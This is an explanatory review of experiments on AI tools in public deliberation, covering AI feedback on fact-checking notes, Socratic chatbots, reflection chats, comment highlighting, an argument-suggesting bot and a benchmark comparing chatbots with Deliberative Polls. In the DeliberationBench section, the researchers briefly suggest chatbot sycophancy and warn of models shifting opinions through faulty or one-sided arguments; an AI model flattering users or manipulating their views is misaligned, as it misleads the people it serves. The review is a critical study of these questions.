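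### Objections to fact-checking notes

On the social network X, volunteers write short Community Notes that add context to misleading posts. X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. In *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments*, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2025) copied the note-writing stage with 893 paid participants, all Democrats or Republicans. Each had ten minutes to write a note on a political post and classify the post as misleading or not, then received feedback and had seven minutes to revise.

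GPT-4 wrote all the feedback, in one of three forms chosen at random. Supportive feedback backed the note with further arguments, neutral feedback rephrased it, and argumentative feedback took the opposite side. About half the writers were told that the feedback came from an AI, and the rest that it came from a human expert. Everyone waited two and a half minutes for it, so that a human author would seem plausible. Afterwards, 1,354 other Democrats and Republicans rated the original and revised notes for helpfulness from 0 to 10.

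Mohammadi and Yasseri conclude that argumentative feedback improved notes the most, but only among writers who took it up. Comparing everyone who got each kind of feedback, as random assignment allows, gives the opposite result. Their supplementary material reports this comparison in log-odds, where 0 means no difference from neutral feedback and a negative number means notes were less likely to improve. The table also converts the log-odds into shares, using a made-up baseline in which half the notes with neutral feedback improved.

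| Feedback | Log-odds, Democratic raters | Share improved | Log-odds, Republican raters | Share improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Supportive | 0.08 | 52% | −0.27 | 43% |
| Argumentative | −0.64 | 34% | −0.33 | 42% |

Both results for argumentative feedback are statistically significant, unlike either result for supportive feedback. A platform that gave every writer counterarguments like these would therefore probably get worse notes than if it had only rephrased the notes.

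The more favourable conclusion depends on uptake, which the researchers measured as the similarity in meaning between the feedback and the revised note. An increase of 0.1 in similarity was associated with 43% higher odds of a better result among Democratic raters and 28% higher odds among Republicans. But GPT-4 writes fluently, so a writer who copied its phrases would score high on uptake and probably produce a more readable note without reconsidering the argument. Writers also chose how much of the feedback to use, and those who used more may have been more careful anyway.

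Even at equal uptake, the advantage of argumentative feedback is doubtful. In the researchers' model, Democratic raters rate notes with argumentative feedback lower than notes with neutral feedback at every level of similarity. Republican raters rate them higher only above a similarity of about 0.85, and the average for argumentative feedback was about 0.77. These estimates are imprecise, and uptake didn't matter significantly more for argumentative feedback than for neutral feedback.

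One likely reason for the poor result is that writers could paste a rephrased note straight into their revision, but couldn't do that with an attack on their note. Another is that GPT-4 had instructions to oppose every note, even correct ones. A writer who had correctly identified a false post would read an argument that the post was fine, and accepting that argument would make the note worse. The experiment can't show how often this happened, because the raters judged helpfulness and nobody checked the notes for accuracy.

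The source label made no significant difference to uptake. For example, when writers criticized a post from the other party and got argumentative feedback, average similarity was 0.777 with the AI label and 0.762 with the human one. The analysis excluded writers who couldn't recall the label afterwards, so inattention doesn't explain the result. The result suggests people didn't follow the feedback merely because they thought an expert or a machine had written it, though they may still have trusted both sources too much.

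### Socratic questions on deliberation.io

A model can prompt a writer for the reasons behind a position instead of arguing against it. In *Beyond argumentation* (2025), the Stanford researcher José Ramón Enríquez reports two preregistered experiments with 5,000 participants in total on deliberation.io, a website built for research on public debate. In the main condition, a language model used Socratic dialogue to prompt participants to spell out arguments for their position. Someone who wrote that people with a mental illness should never own guns might have to explain why a diagnosis is a good guide to who is dangerous.

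The first experiment was about this issue, gun rules based on mental health. It compared the Socratic dialogue with writing a reflective paragraph alone, talking with an AI about one's emotions, and having an AI correct one's grammar. The dialogue significantly moderated extreme positions compared with the other activities. People with extreme views often give a slightly milder answer when asked again, but that would happen in every group, so it can't explain the difference.

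The second experiment compared the dialogue only with grammar correction, on three issues:

| Issue | Effect of the Socratic dialogue on extreme positions |
|---|---|
| Abortion | moderated, with the largest effect |
| Handgun regulation | moderated, with a smaller effect |
| Voter ID requirements | moderated, with a smaller effect |

Abortion was also the issue on which Democrats and Republicans initially agreed most, so participants may have had more common ground to find. People with extreme positions also donated more across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments. Because donating costs money, it is better evidence of a real change than a new position on a slider.

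A more moderate position isn't necessarily better reasoned, since an extreme position can be correct. The effects were concentrated among people who were unsure of their views, readily followed political leaders, or rarely talked with supporters of the other party. These people may have thought least about the issue and had the most to gain from questions, or they may have been the easiest to influence. Participants felt equally in control in every condition, but people can feel in control while a conversation influences them.

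### The registered trial

Enríquez analysed the conversations and concluded that people became more moderate because they considered other perspectives, not because their arguments improved. This is surprising, because the original aim seems to have been to improve arguments. Braley (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes*, registered a trial on deliberation.io about whether people with mental illnesses should be able to buy guns. It has the same four activities as the first experiment, and a planned second stage on other topics. Braley is on the team behind the website, with Enríquez, Pentland and others, so the trial and the first experiment are very probably part of the same project, although the registry entry lists no resulting papers.

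The plan had two main outcomes. The first was how thoughtful each participant's argument was, which people and a language model would score from 0 to 6 based on its clarity, coherence and depth. The second was movement from an extreme position towards the middle. The registry entry contains no results for either. The abstract of *Beyond argumentation* reports the movement in positions, but mentions argument quality only to rule it out as the cause of that movement.

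The dialogue could improve people's arguments without that improvement causing their positions to moderate. For example, the average score might rise from 3 to 4, while people whose arguments improved moderated no more than anyone else. The planned comparison of average scores would show whether arguments improved, which matters more for a writing tool than the change in positions does.

The plan also included two conditions that aren't in the abstract. In one, participants would just wait for two minutes, about as long as the dialogue was expected to take. In the other, they would get cash or a lottery ticket if their argument ranked in the top quarter. The second stage would have about 2,000 people in each of two groups. With groups that large and the variation seen in a pilot, a difference of about 3 percentage points in the share of people who moderate would be statistically significant,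 so an effect described as "significant" could be quite small.

Braley submitted the registry entry on 26 February 2025, but it gives 6 to 28 February as the dates of the first intervention. If the researchers kept to that schedule, most of the data may already have existed when they registered the plan, which would make it weaker protection against choosing outcomes to fit the results. But they may have started late or filed an earlier plan elsewhere.

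### Reflection before a group discussion

Another trial tested whether AI questions improve what people go on to say to each other. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, assigned 1,173 Americans to one of three activities, each lasting seven minutes:

- **AI-guided reflection:** A chatbot helped participants state their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how an opponent might argue. It had instructions not to praise, criticize or persuade.
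- **Written reflection:** Participants answered the same three questions alone in writing.
- **Video:** Participants watched a video that had nothing to do with the policy.

They then discussed a policy for ten minutes by text in groups of three, without AI. The policies were work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), police use of live facial recognition, and an end to federal funding for public broadcasting.

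Li and colleagues scored the discussions with the Discourse Quality Index, a political science measure of deliberative quality that gives points for justifying a position, respecting other people and their counterarguments, and seeking agreement. Saying only "I'm against it" scores low. One participant scored high by acknowledging that live facial recognition has advantages, then arguing that searches with a warrant after a crime would achieve the same without constant surveillance.

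The table gives differences between conditions as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. A *d* of 0.2 is usually called small and 0.5 medium.

| Comparison | All 391 groups | 303 groups with opposing views |
|---|---|---|
| AI-guided reflection and video | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| AI-guided reflection and written reflection | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Written reflection and video | no detectable difference | 0.08, not significant |

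A *d* of 0.31 means that about 62% of the groups with AI-guided reflection scored above the median group in the video condition. In groups whose members already agreed, the three activities led to discussions of similar quality.

The same language model, Gemma 4, ran the reflection chats and scored the messages, so its scores might be biased towards habits it had encouraged, such as mentioning the opposing view. However, the index is meant to reward some of those habits, and Li and colleagues found that the model's scores agreed well with those of a different model and with human checks of 108 messages. Human scores for all the messages would be more convincing, because the effect is modest.

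Participants rated their certainty about their position after the reflection and again after the discussion. Li and colleagues don't report any significant difference in certainty, so the better discussions apparently didn't depend on people becoming more or less sure of themselves. Before the discussion, about 30% of people who used the chatbot changed their position on a seven-point scale, compared with 23% after written reflection and 17% after the video, although the total change by the end was similar in all three conditions.

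People who wrote alone rated their understanding of the policy lower than the other two groups did, with a *d* of about 0.2. Psychologists have found that people overestimate how well they understand how things work until they try to explain them, a bias called the illusion of explanatory depth. Writing alone may have exposed gaps that talking with the chatbot left hidden. Or the chatbot may have helped people work through the gaps, but nobody tested what participants actually knew about the policies.

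### Building counterarguments or receiving them

Teachers often ask students to argue against their own view, on the theory that people find their own reasons more convincing than other people's. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, tested this with GPT-5.1 and 527 Americans. Some participants defended their own view on an issue such as voting by mail, while the AI supplied counterarguments. Others argued against their own view while the AI challenged them. A group of 58 wrote essays alone, for or against their own view.

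At first, supplying the counterarguments moved people's positions further towards the other side (*d* = 0.20) and did more to narrow the gap between how they rated allies and opponents (*d* = 0.21). Defending their view against the AI also moved people's positions more than defending it in an essay (*d* = 0.43). People who argued against their own view changed their position no more with the AI than in an essay, and they reported less understanding of the other side's perspective (*d* = 0.53).

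But people in the two AI conditions also read different arguments. Those who built counterarguments to their own view read the AI's fluent case for it, while those who defended their view read a fluent case against it. The difference in results may therefore be due to which arguments people read rather than who came up with them. Also, about 17% of those assigned to argue against their own view didn't do so. A cleaner test would have the AI ask questions that help people build the opposing case, without defending either side.

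Among people who argued against their own view, a collaborative AI, which looked for common ground, improved feelings about opponents more than an adversarial one did (*d* = 0.26).

Two weeks later, the people who had built counterarguments scored slightly higher on a general measure of seeing things from other people's perspective. Zhu and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and the comparison included only ten people from the essay group. Scores also did not change significantly over the study as a whole. The evidence for a delayed benefit is therefore weak, though it is enough to justify another experiment.

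Other studies support both approaches. In two experiments with 1,035 Americans (Hruschka and Appel, 2026), people moderated their positions after a chatbot gave them counterarguments. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) had 203 people defend their own side or the opposite one, in a debate or in writing, with other participants as judges. Defending the opposite side reduced hostility towards opponents. Arguing against their own view may work better when people are trying to convince human judges than when a chatbot keeps defending their real opinion.

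### What the comparisons isolate

A machine's comments could help a writer because they assess the argument correctly, because they give the writer more time to think, or because they make the writer state reasons. Each comparison separates some of these causes and leaves others mixed together:

| Comparison | Main difference | What remains mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| Argumentative and neutral feedback on notes | objections to the note | the objections, and the lack of a rewording to copy |
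| Socratic dialogue and grammar correction | questions about reasons | the questions, giving reasons, and thinking about the issue for longer |
| Socratic dialogue and reflective paragraph | an AI that asks questions | the questions, and the extra effort that a conversation may prompt |
| AI-guided and written reflection | an AI that responds to the answers | the content of its responses, and the extra effort |
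| Supplied counterarguments and an essay | a conversation with an opponent | the counterarguments, and having a conversation at all |

All three activities in the reflection trial took seven minutes, so time to think can't explain the results. Stating reasons doesn't seem to be enough, since people who answered the same questions in writing had no better discussions than people who watched a video. The writing group also ended up with slightly more extreme positions than the video group. Something about the exchange with the chatbot helped, but a person who asked the same questions might have helped just as much.

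None of these experiments tested whether an accurate assessment helps. GPT-4 generated counterarguments to good and bad notes alike, the reflection chatbot had instructions not to criticize, and the Socratic model generated questions without a verdict. So any benefits from these tools are not evidence that a machine's verdicts improve people's arguments.

Researchers could test this by giving some writers machine feedback on their own argument and others machine feedback on somebody else's argument for the same position. Both groups would spend the same time revising and see equally fluent comments. If both improved equally, the benefit would come from being prompted to think again, and a list of standard questions might work as well. If feedback on the writer's own argument worked better, the machine's assessment itself would be useful. Researchers should also make some of the feedback deliberately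 wrong, to find out whether writers reject it or follow it and make a good argument worse.

### Skill after the AI is gone

None of the AI experiments described here tested whether people could write or judge arguments on a new topic without help. The reflection trial came closest, in that people talked to each other without the chatbot. But they did so soon after using it and about the same policy, so they may have used points they had just prepared.

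The follow-ups measured attitudes. A month after the Socratic dialogues, only some of the changes in position had lasted, and there was little change on issues that participants hadn't discussed. This doesn't rule out a general gain in reasoning, because someone can reason better about an issue and keep the same position. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, participants repeated the task with the AI two weeks later. Braley's plan included two reasoning puzzles before and after the intervention, which would have been a small test of general skill.

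A classroom study without AI shows what a proper test could look like. Iordanou and Kuhn had 127 young adolescents discuss gas and solar energy in writing, with the same evidence available to everyone. Some exchanged messages with classmates who disagreed with them, and others only with classmates on their own side. Those who had faced opponents used evidence better in their final essays and also did better in essays on a topic they had never discussed. The researchers assigned whole classrooms to the two conditions, so differences between classes could explain part of the gain. A chatbot could replace the opposing classmates in the same design, as long as pupils still wrote the essay on the new topic alone.

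## Argument quality and changes of opinion in group discussion

Suppose the council invites residents to discuss closing Mill Lane. If good arguments change no more minds in the group than bad ones, a program that can tell them apart won't change the outcome by drawing attention to the good ones. It might still make the discussion more thorough or polite.

### Do well-argued discussions move people?

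In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) studied three large online events where people read balanced briefing materials, discussed policy proposals in small groups and put questions to experts. Participants rated each proposal from 0 to 10 in surveys beforehand and at the end. Two of the events, run with the technology company Meta, had comparison groups that only answered the surveys.

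The researchers wanted to know whether people changed rank in their support for a proposal, which they call opinion mixing. They measured this with Kendall's correlation between the first and second answers, which depends only on who ranks above whom. The correlation isn't lowered if everyone moves two points towards the proposal, but it falls if some supporters and sceptics swap sides, even if the average doesn't move.

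| | 2022 event | 2023 event |
|---|---|---|
| People who deliberated | 6,342 | 1,529 |
| People who only answered the surveys | 6,101 | 1,094 |
| Median correlation, deliberated | 0.248 | 0.327 |
| Median correlation, surveys only | 0.296 | 0.385 |
| Questions with more mixing after deliberation | 69 of 71 | 41 of 44 |

The effect is very consistent but small. A correlation of 0.248 means that about 38% of pairs of people swapped places, compared with 35% in the group that did nothing between the surveys. Most of the mixing would apparently have happened anyway, because people don't always answer the same question the same way twice. The comparison also can't show that arguments caused the extra mixing, because the people who deliberated also read the briefing materials and heard the experts.

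Deliberation didn't reliably bring opinions closer together. In the 2022 event, opinions became more spread out on 39% of questions among people who deliberated, but on only 3% in the comparison group.

To find out what changed people's opinions, Goyal and colleagues studied a third event, held in 2021 with 38 American colleges and universities. Its 617 participants discussed eight proposals, such as an annual wealth tax and a grant of $1,000 a month for every adult. GPT-4o coded whether each of their 6,232 statements opposed the proposal (0), was neutral (1) or supported it (2), and GPT-4 rated each statement's justification and novelty from 1 to 5. The researchers averaged these scores for each group and proposal, and compared the averages with the change in the group's average opinion.

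Call the group's expressed support *S*, its justification *J* and its novelty *N*, each measured from the average. Leaving out some terms close to zero and the adjustments for starting opinion, length of discussion and topic, the fitted model predicts a shift of

*S* × (1.60 + 0.47*J* − 0.12*N*)

A group whose statements were half a point more supportive than average would move 0.80 points further towards the proposal if its justification was average, and 1.04 points further if its justification was one point above average. Justification made no difference on its own, as one would expect if well-justified statements for and against a proposal move opinion in opposite directions.

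The estimate for justification (0.47) is statistically significant and the one for novelty (−0.12) is not, so Goyal and colleagues conclude that justification strengthens the link between support and opinion change but see no such role for novelty. But the range of plausible values is wide for both, from 0.07 to 0.87 for justification and from −0.69 to 0.45 for novelty. If the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, the gap between them could be due to chance. The evidence that justification plays a role is therefore stronger than the evidence that it matters more than novelty.

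### Why this is only a correlation

Nobody assigned groups to hear well-justified or poor arguments, so argument quality may not have caused the changes of opinion. A group with several confident, experienced speakers might hear more examples and also follow those speakers more readily, whatever they said. Participants may also have changed their minds while reading the briefing materials and then spoken in favour of their new opinion, in which case the change of opinion would have led to the statements.

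Goyal and colleagues checked the second possibility by looking only at people who said nothing about a proposal, on average 28% of the group. These listeners also moved towards the side the others supported, and again moved more when justification was high. A silent person's change of mind can't have shaped what the others said, so this is fairly good evidence that the discussion influenced listeners. But it doesn't show that they weighed the arguments, because someone who hears six neighbours support a proposal may go along with them without considering their reasons.

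An experiment could settle this. The moderator would ask randomly chosen groups to back up each point and the rest to keep their points short, then compare how far each group moved towards the side with the better arguments.

### What the language models measured

GPT-4 scored justification by how far a statement "includes examples or anecdotes to support the speaker's point". The comment about the sister's bakery and the complaint about two broken Hondas would score high on this measure. The argument that slower cars kill fewer pedestrians would score low unless the speaker added a story. The finding therefore fits equally well with the idea that people respond to vivid examples, including ones that prove very little, so it isn't evidence that strong arguments move groups.

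The researchers checked the model's coding against human judgment only for support. Four graduate students labelled 40 statements, and all four agreed on only 15. A typical student's labels were no closer to the average of the other three than the model's were. For justification and novelty, the researchers relied on an earlier study in which language models had coded such statements about as reliably as people.

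Random coding errors usually make a relationship look weaker than it is. To judge novelty, a coder has to keep track of everything the group has already heard, so the null result for novelty may only mean that GPT-4 judged it badly.

Other errors could create a relationship that isn't there. Suppose GPT-4o identifies a speaker's side more accurately when the speaker gives an example. Its codes for support would then contain fewer errors in groups with many examples, and support would predict opinion change better in those groups, even if the examples persuaded nobody. Language models' ratings of arguments often differ from people's, so it would be worth having people code a few hundred statements for all three properties and repeating the analysis.

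### Better replies, same opinions

Researchers can directly vary the quality of an argument by having a language model write it. In *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025) asked 3,303 people in the United States and Britain to state a position on a political issue that mattered to them and give their reasons. GPT-4 then wrote a counterargument. The researchers randomly varied whether it used evidence or emotion, whether it was respectful, whether it signalled willingness to compromise, and whether its author seemed to support a party. Three human coders scored people's replies, according to *Respect instead of sarcasm*, The Decoder's news report on the study.

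| Feature of the counterargument | Increase in high-quality replies |
|---|---|
| Evidence instead of emotion | 6 points |
| Respectful instead of disrespectful | 9 points |
| Willing to compromise | 5 points |
| No party mentioned | 4 to 5 points |

With all four features, the estimated share of high-quality replies rose from 24% to 47%. Directly comparing the roughly 150 people who got the best combination with the roughly 150 who got the worst gives a smaller rise, from 29% to 47%. A reply counted as high-quality if it was respectful, avoided partisan attacks, and either linked a reason to its position or showed willingness to compromise. This is a modest standard, since a polite reply that offered a compromise but no reasons would pass.

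People who got evidence or a respectful tone also said they were more open to other views on the issue. But none of the four features changed people's positions or how certain they were of them.

In the experiment, people's opinions moved no further after a polite, evidence-based counterargument than after a rude or emotional one. Everybody received a counterargument, so the experiment can't show whether counterarguments had any effect at all. People had chosen the issue themselves, so their opinions were probably harder to shift than most.

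That may explain why the result differs from the one for the American students. About 14% of the students' answers before the event were "no opinion", and they had a whole session to discuss proposals such as ways to fund a Civilian Climate Corps. People in the other experiment read one message about something they already cared about. That experiment is better evidence about causes because it used random assignment, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when a group discusses an unfamiliar question.

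Disrespectful wording also made people rate the argument as weaker and its author as less informed, whether or not the argument used evidence. Human ratings of argument quality can therefore partly reflect tone.

An earlier experiment, reported in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle and Bail, 2023), brought supporters and opponents of gun regulation together in online chats (1,574 people, according to the magazine Nautilus). GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind today's chatbots, suggested to some of them how to rephrase a message before sending it, so that the other person would feel understood. The suggestions similarly improved the tone and people's opinion of the conversation, but not their agreement on policy. This isn't surprising, because the assistant mostly changed the wording of people's points rather than the content, so the experiment tested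 courtesy more than argument quality.

### Highlighting the best comments

In these experiments, language models wrote or reworded arguments. Other tools assess what participants have written and act on the result. Behrendt, Wagner and Harmeling (2024), in *Supporting Online Discussions*, describe one for adhocracy+, an open-source platform on which citizens discuss local and national questions. It gives every comment a score for deliberative quality called AQuA:

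AQuA = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*₂₀*f*₂₀

Each *f* is a small model's prediction of one feature, such as whether the comment gives a justification, refers to other users or contains sarcasm. These models learned from examples that experts labelled. The weights *w* come from ratings by non-experts and are negative for features associated with poor comments. The platform puts the highest-scoring comments (at most three, and only those that pass a minimum score) at the top of the page and marks them in green. The designers hoped that users would imitate these comments, as readers of the *New York Times* seem to do when its editors highlight good comments.

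A later paper with the same title (Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues, 2025, in *Supporting Online Discussions*) reports a test from July 2024. In Germany, 1,356 people spent ten days discussing in small groups whether to legalize active euthanasia or restrict the sale of alcohol. Some groups saw the AQuA highlights, while others saw randomly chosen ones. The researchers also tested a second tool, which invited people to answer a comment that either opposed their own position or was chosen at random.

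| Version of the platform | Comments per person | Rating for reasoning (1–7) | Rating for responding to each other (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra feature | 9.2 | 5.51 | 4.97 |
| Highlights chosen by AQuA | 9.4 | 5.67 | not reported |
| Highlights chosen at random | 9.6 | 5.49 | not reported |
| Invitation to answer an opposing comment | 12.7 | not reported | 5.64 |
| Invitation to answer a random comment | 13.0 | not reported | 5.41 |

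Highlighting made no significant difference to any of these outcomes. People who were invited to reply wrote three or four more comments each and felt that others responded more, but a random comment worked about as well as one the machine chose. Without the versions that used random comments, the researchers could easily have credited the AI with an improvement that came from asking people to reply.

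The machine's choices may still help a little. Ratings for reasoning were 0.16 points higher with the AQuA highlights than with no highlights, and some less strict statistical comparisons favoured the AI versions of both tools. The researchers hadn't planned those comparisons, so they treat them only as a reason for further study. In a preliminary analysis of the comments themselves, discussions of euthanasia were better with highlights, but again who or what had chosen them didn't seem to matter.

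One possible reason is that AQuA measures politeness more accurately than substance. Its models reached an F1 of 0.97 for polite forms of address but 0.69 for justification and 0.37 for relevance. Participants already rated civility at 6.8 out of 7, so it had almost no room to improve. Members of a small group can also read every comment, whereas highlights might be more useful in a discussion with thousands. The evaluation doesn't cover changes of opinion.

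### Adding missing arguments

A council might worry more about good arguments that nobody raises than about bad ones. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, built ArgumentBot to address this problem. They first compiled a list of arguments about the use of AI in healthcare from the responses of 66 experts. While four or five people discussed this topic in a ten-minute chat, a language model compared their messages with the list. After two, five and eight minutes, it picked a missing argument at random and posted it as a question, such as "Have you considered reliability?", followed by a short explanation.

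Vuk and colleagues ran two experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 people in Britain. The bot appeared as a moderator in some groups and as an ordinary participant in others. In the second experiment, some groups also learned that it was an AI. The table shows how many different arguments the human members of a group mentioned.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No bot | 14.7 | 15.4 |
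| Moderator | 16.2 | 17.4 |
| Participant | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| AI moderator | not tested | 16.6 |
| AI participant | not tested | 16.4 |

Groups with a moderator bot mentioned between 8% and 13% more arguments, or one or two extra per group. The bot had posted three arguments, so the whole increase could come from people repeating or answering them. This would still be useful, because the group would be discussing points it had missed, but the increase isn't evidence that the bot helped people think of arguments themselves.

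GPT-4o counted the arguments, and two of the researchers agreed with it on 80 of 100 comments. Part of the increase could be a counting error if GPT-4o detects an argument more easily when someone uses the bot's phrase for it. The researchers could check this by having people who don't know which groups had a bot recount the arguments.

The bot didn't make participation more balanced, and in the second experiment it made participants feel they had less opportunity to contribute. They also rated the discussion as less representative in most versions. Many participants felt that ten minutes was too short, and the bot sometimes interrupted an exchange with an unrelated point. Labelling the bot as an AI made no significant difference to the number of arguments.

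ArgumentBot identifies which arguments are missing from a discussion, but doesn't judge how good they are. Experts had already chosen the arguments, so it avoids many of the errors a machine judge would make. But a real discussion of Mill Lane would need its own list of arguments, and whoever wrote it would decide which views the bot could raise. Vuk and colleagues acknowledge that their list left out fringe opinions. They had no hypothesis about changes of opinion, so it's unknown whether the extra arguments changed anyone's mind.

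Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI should help large numbers of people deliberate without drawing conclusions for them, for example by prompting reflection, grouping similar opinions and recommending comments. The results for adhocracy+ fit this view, since the invitation to reply helped and the machine's judgment added little. But helping and judging are hard to separate, because a program that decides which comments people see first, or which arguments are missing, has already made a judgment that affects the discussion.

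### Comparing chatbots with Deliberative Polls

If a machine changes people's opinions, it would help to be able to tell good influence from bad. One proposal is to compare the machine's influence with that of a Deliberative Poll, the kind of event that Goyal and colleagues studied. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s to find out what a random sample of citizens would think about an issue if they had the time and information to consider it.

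In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. They had 4,088 Americans rate some of these proposals before and after a conversation with one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters of the participants discussed the policy and the rest talked about travel. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade; according to the paper's supplement, the only instruction for the policy conversations was not to reveal the model's name or maker.

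About 44% of the people who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Across proposals, the average shifts tended to go in the same direction as those in the earlier polls. This association was statistically significant for the proposals on American politics (p = 0.02) and on how chatbots should behave (p = 0.01). The researchers found no such association among people who had talked about travel. That group had only about 85 people per topic, compared with about 255 for the policy conversations, so its averages were noisier and an association would have been harder to detect.

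The six models had very similar effects on people's opinions, although people liked some models much better than others. GPT-5 got significantly lower ratings than the other models on most qualities, such as how compelling and enjoyable it was.

On the political proposals, the polls had narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on the 0–10 scale, but the chatbot conversations left it almost unchanged (+0.03). Opinions became slightly more spread out after the conversations, though not significantly more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be the reason, since a chatbot that agrees with its user gives people less cause to reconsider than a neighbour who disagrees, but they didn't test this.

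### Does a match show that the influence is good?

Hewitt and colleagues argue that people who disagree about policy can still agree that a Deliberative Poll is a fair way to form an opinion. If a chatbot changes people's opinions in the way such a poll would, that is some reason to think its influence is acceptable. The advantage of this standard is that nobody has to decide first whether a policy such as a wealth tax is a good idea.

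But the benchmark compares only the results of the two processes. A fair discussion and a misleading conversation can move people in the same direction, just as Anna Lind's argument and Max Hall's support the same conclusion. The researchers accept this. In a later article, *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt warn that a model could move people the "right" way with faulty arguments or by presenting only one side. They recommend using the benchmark alongside tests of whether models leave people with true beliefs and represent different views fairly.

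Averages also hide who moved. Here are four invented people who rate a proposal from 0 to 10:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| After a Deliberative Poll | 5 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| After a chatbot | 1 | 4 | 9 | 10 | 6 |

The average rises by one point in both cases, but the poll brings the four people's opinions closer together and the chatbot moves them further apart. Hewitt and colleagues partly addressed this by checking subgroups, and found that the association held within each party and among people with similar starting opinions.

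A correlation also ignores the overall size of the shifts. If the polls moved opinion on three proposals by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 points, and a chatbot moved it by 2, 4 and 6 points, the correlation would be perfect, even though a ten-minute chat had ten times the effect of a day of discussion.

The standard itself can be wrong. Organizers choose the briefing materials and the experts, so if their choices lean the same way as the models, a high correlation would reflect a shared bias. The polls also go out of date. The researchers left out immigration and other issues because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. A chatbot with newer facts might rightly move people in the opposite direction. Of the 65 proposals, 36 concern chatbots, so only 29 provide evidence on other policies.

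For these reasons, Kroner Dale and colleagues don't aim for a perfect correlation, but they think a near-zero or negative one should prompt an investigation. That seems the right use for the benchmark, because it can show that a model moves people in an unexpected direction, and someone can then read the conversations to find out why.

### Would people take part?

These tools can't help a discussion if people refuse to join it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 people in Germany. Each person read six descriptions of tasks in a public deliberation, such as summarizing contributions or checking facts. In three of the descriptions, chosen at random, an AI did the task, and in the other three a human did.

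People were less willing to take part when an AI did the task, and they expected a worse discussion. Both differences were about 0.3 points, or 15% and 22% of the typical spread in people's answers, so the reluctance was modest. It was especially clear for summarizing content, highlighting and organizing arguments, and combining opinions, the tasks many researchers consider most promising for AI. People showed no such reluctance about AI fact-checkers.

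The average doesn't show how willingness varied with people's views of AI. People who saw large benefits and few risks in AI were about as willing to join a discussion that used it as one that didn't, while sceptics were much less willing to join one that used it. If sceptics stay away, the remaining participants no longer represent the public. This would matter most in a discussion about AI itself, such as a debate on AI in healthcare, where the sceptics' votes would be missing even if ArgumentBot added their arguments.

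The scenarios were hypothetical, and people may feel differently once they have used such a tool. The AI label made little difference in the ArgumentBot experiments, but the participants were paid and had already joined. A council could test whether an AI moderator affects who turns up by sending real invitations to a meeting about Mill Lane, half mentioning an AI moderator and half a human one.
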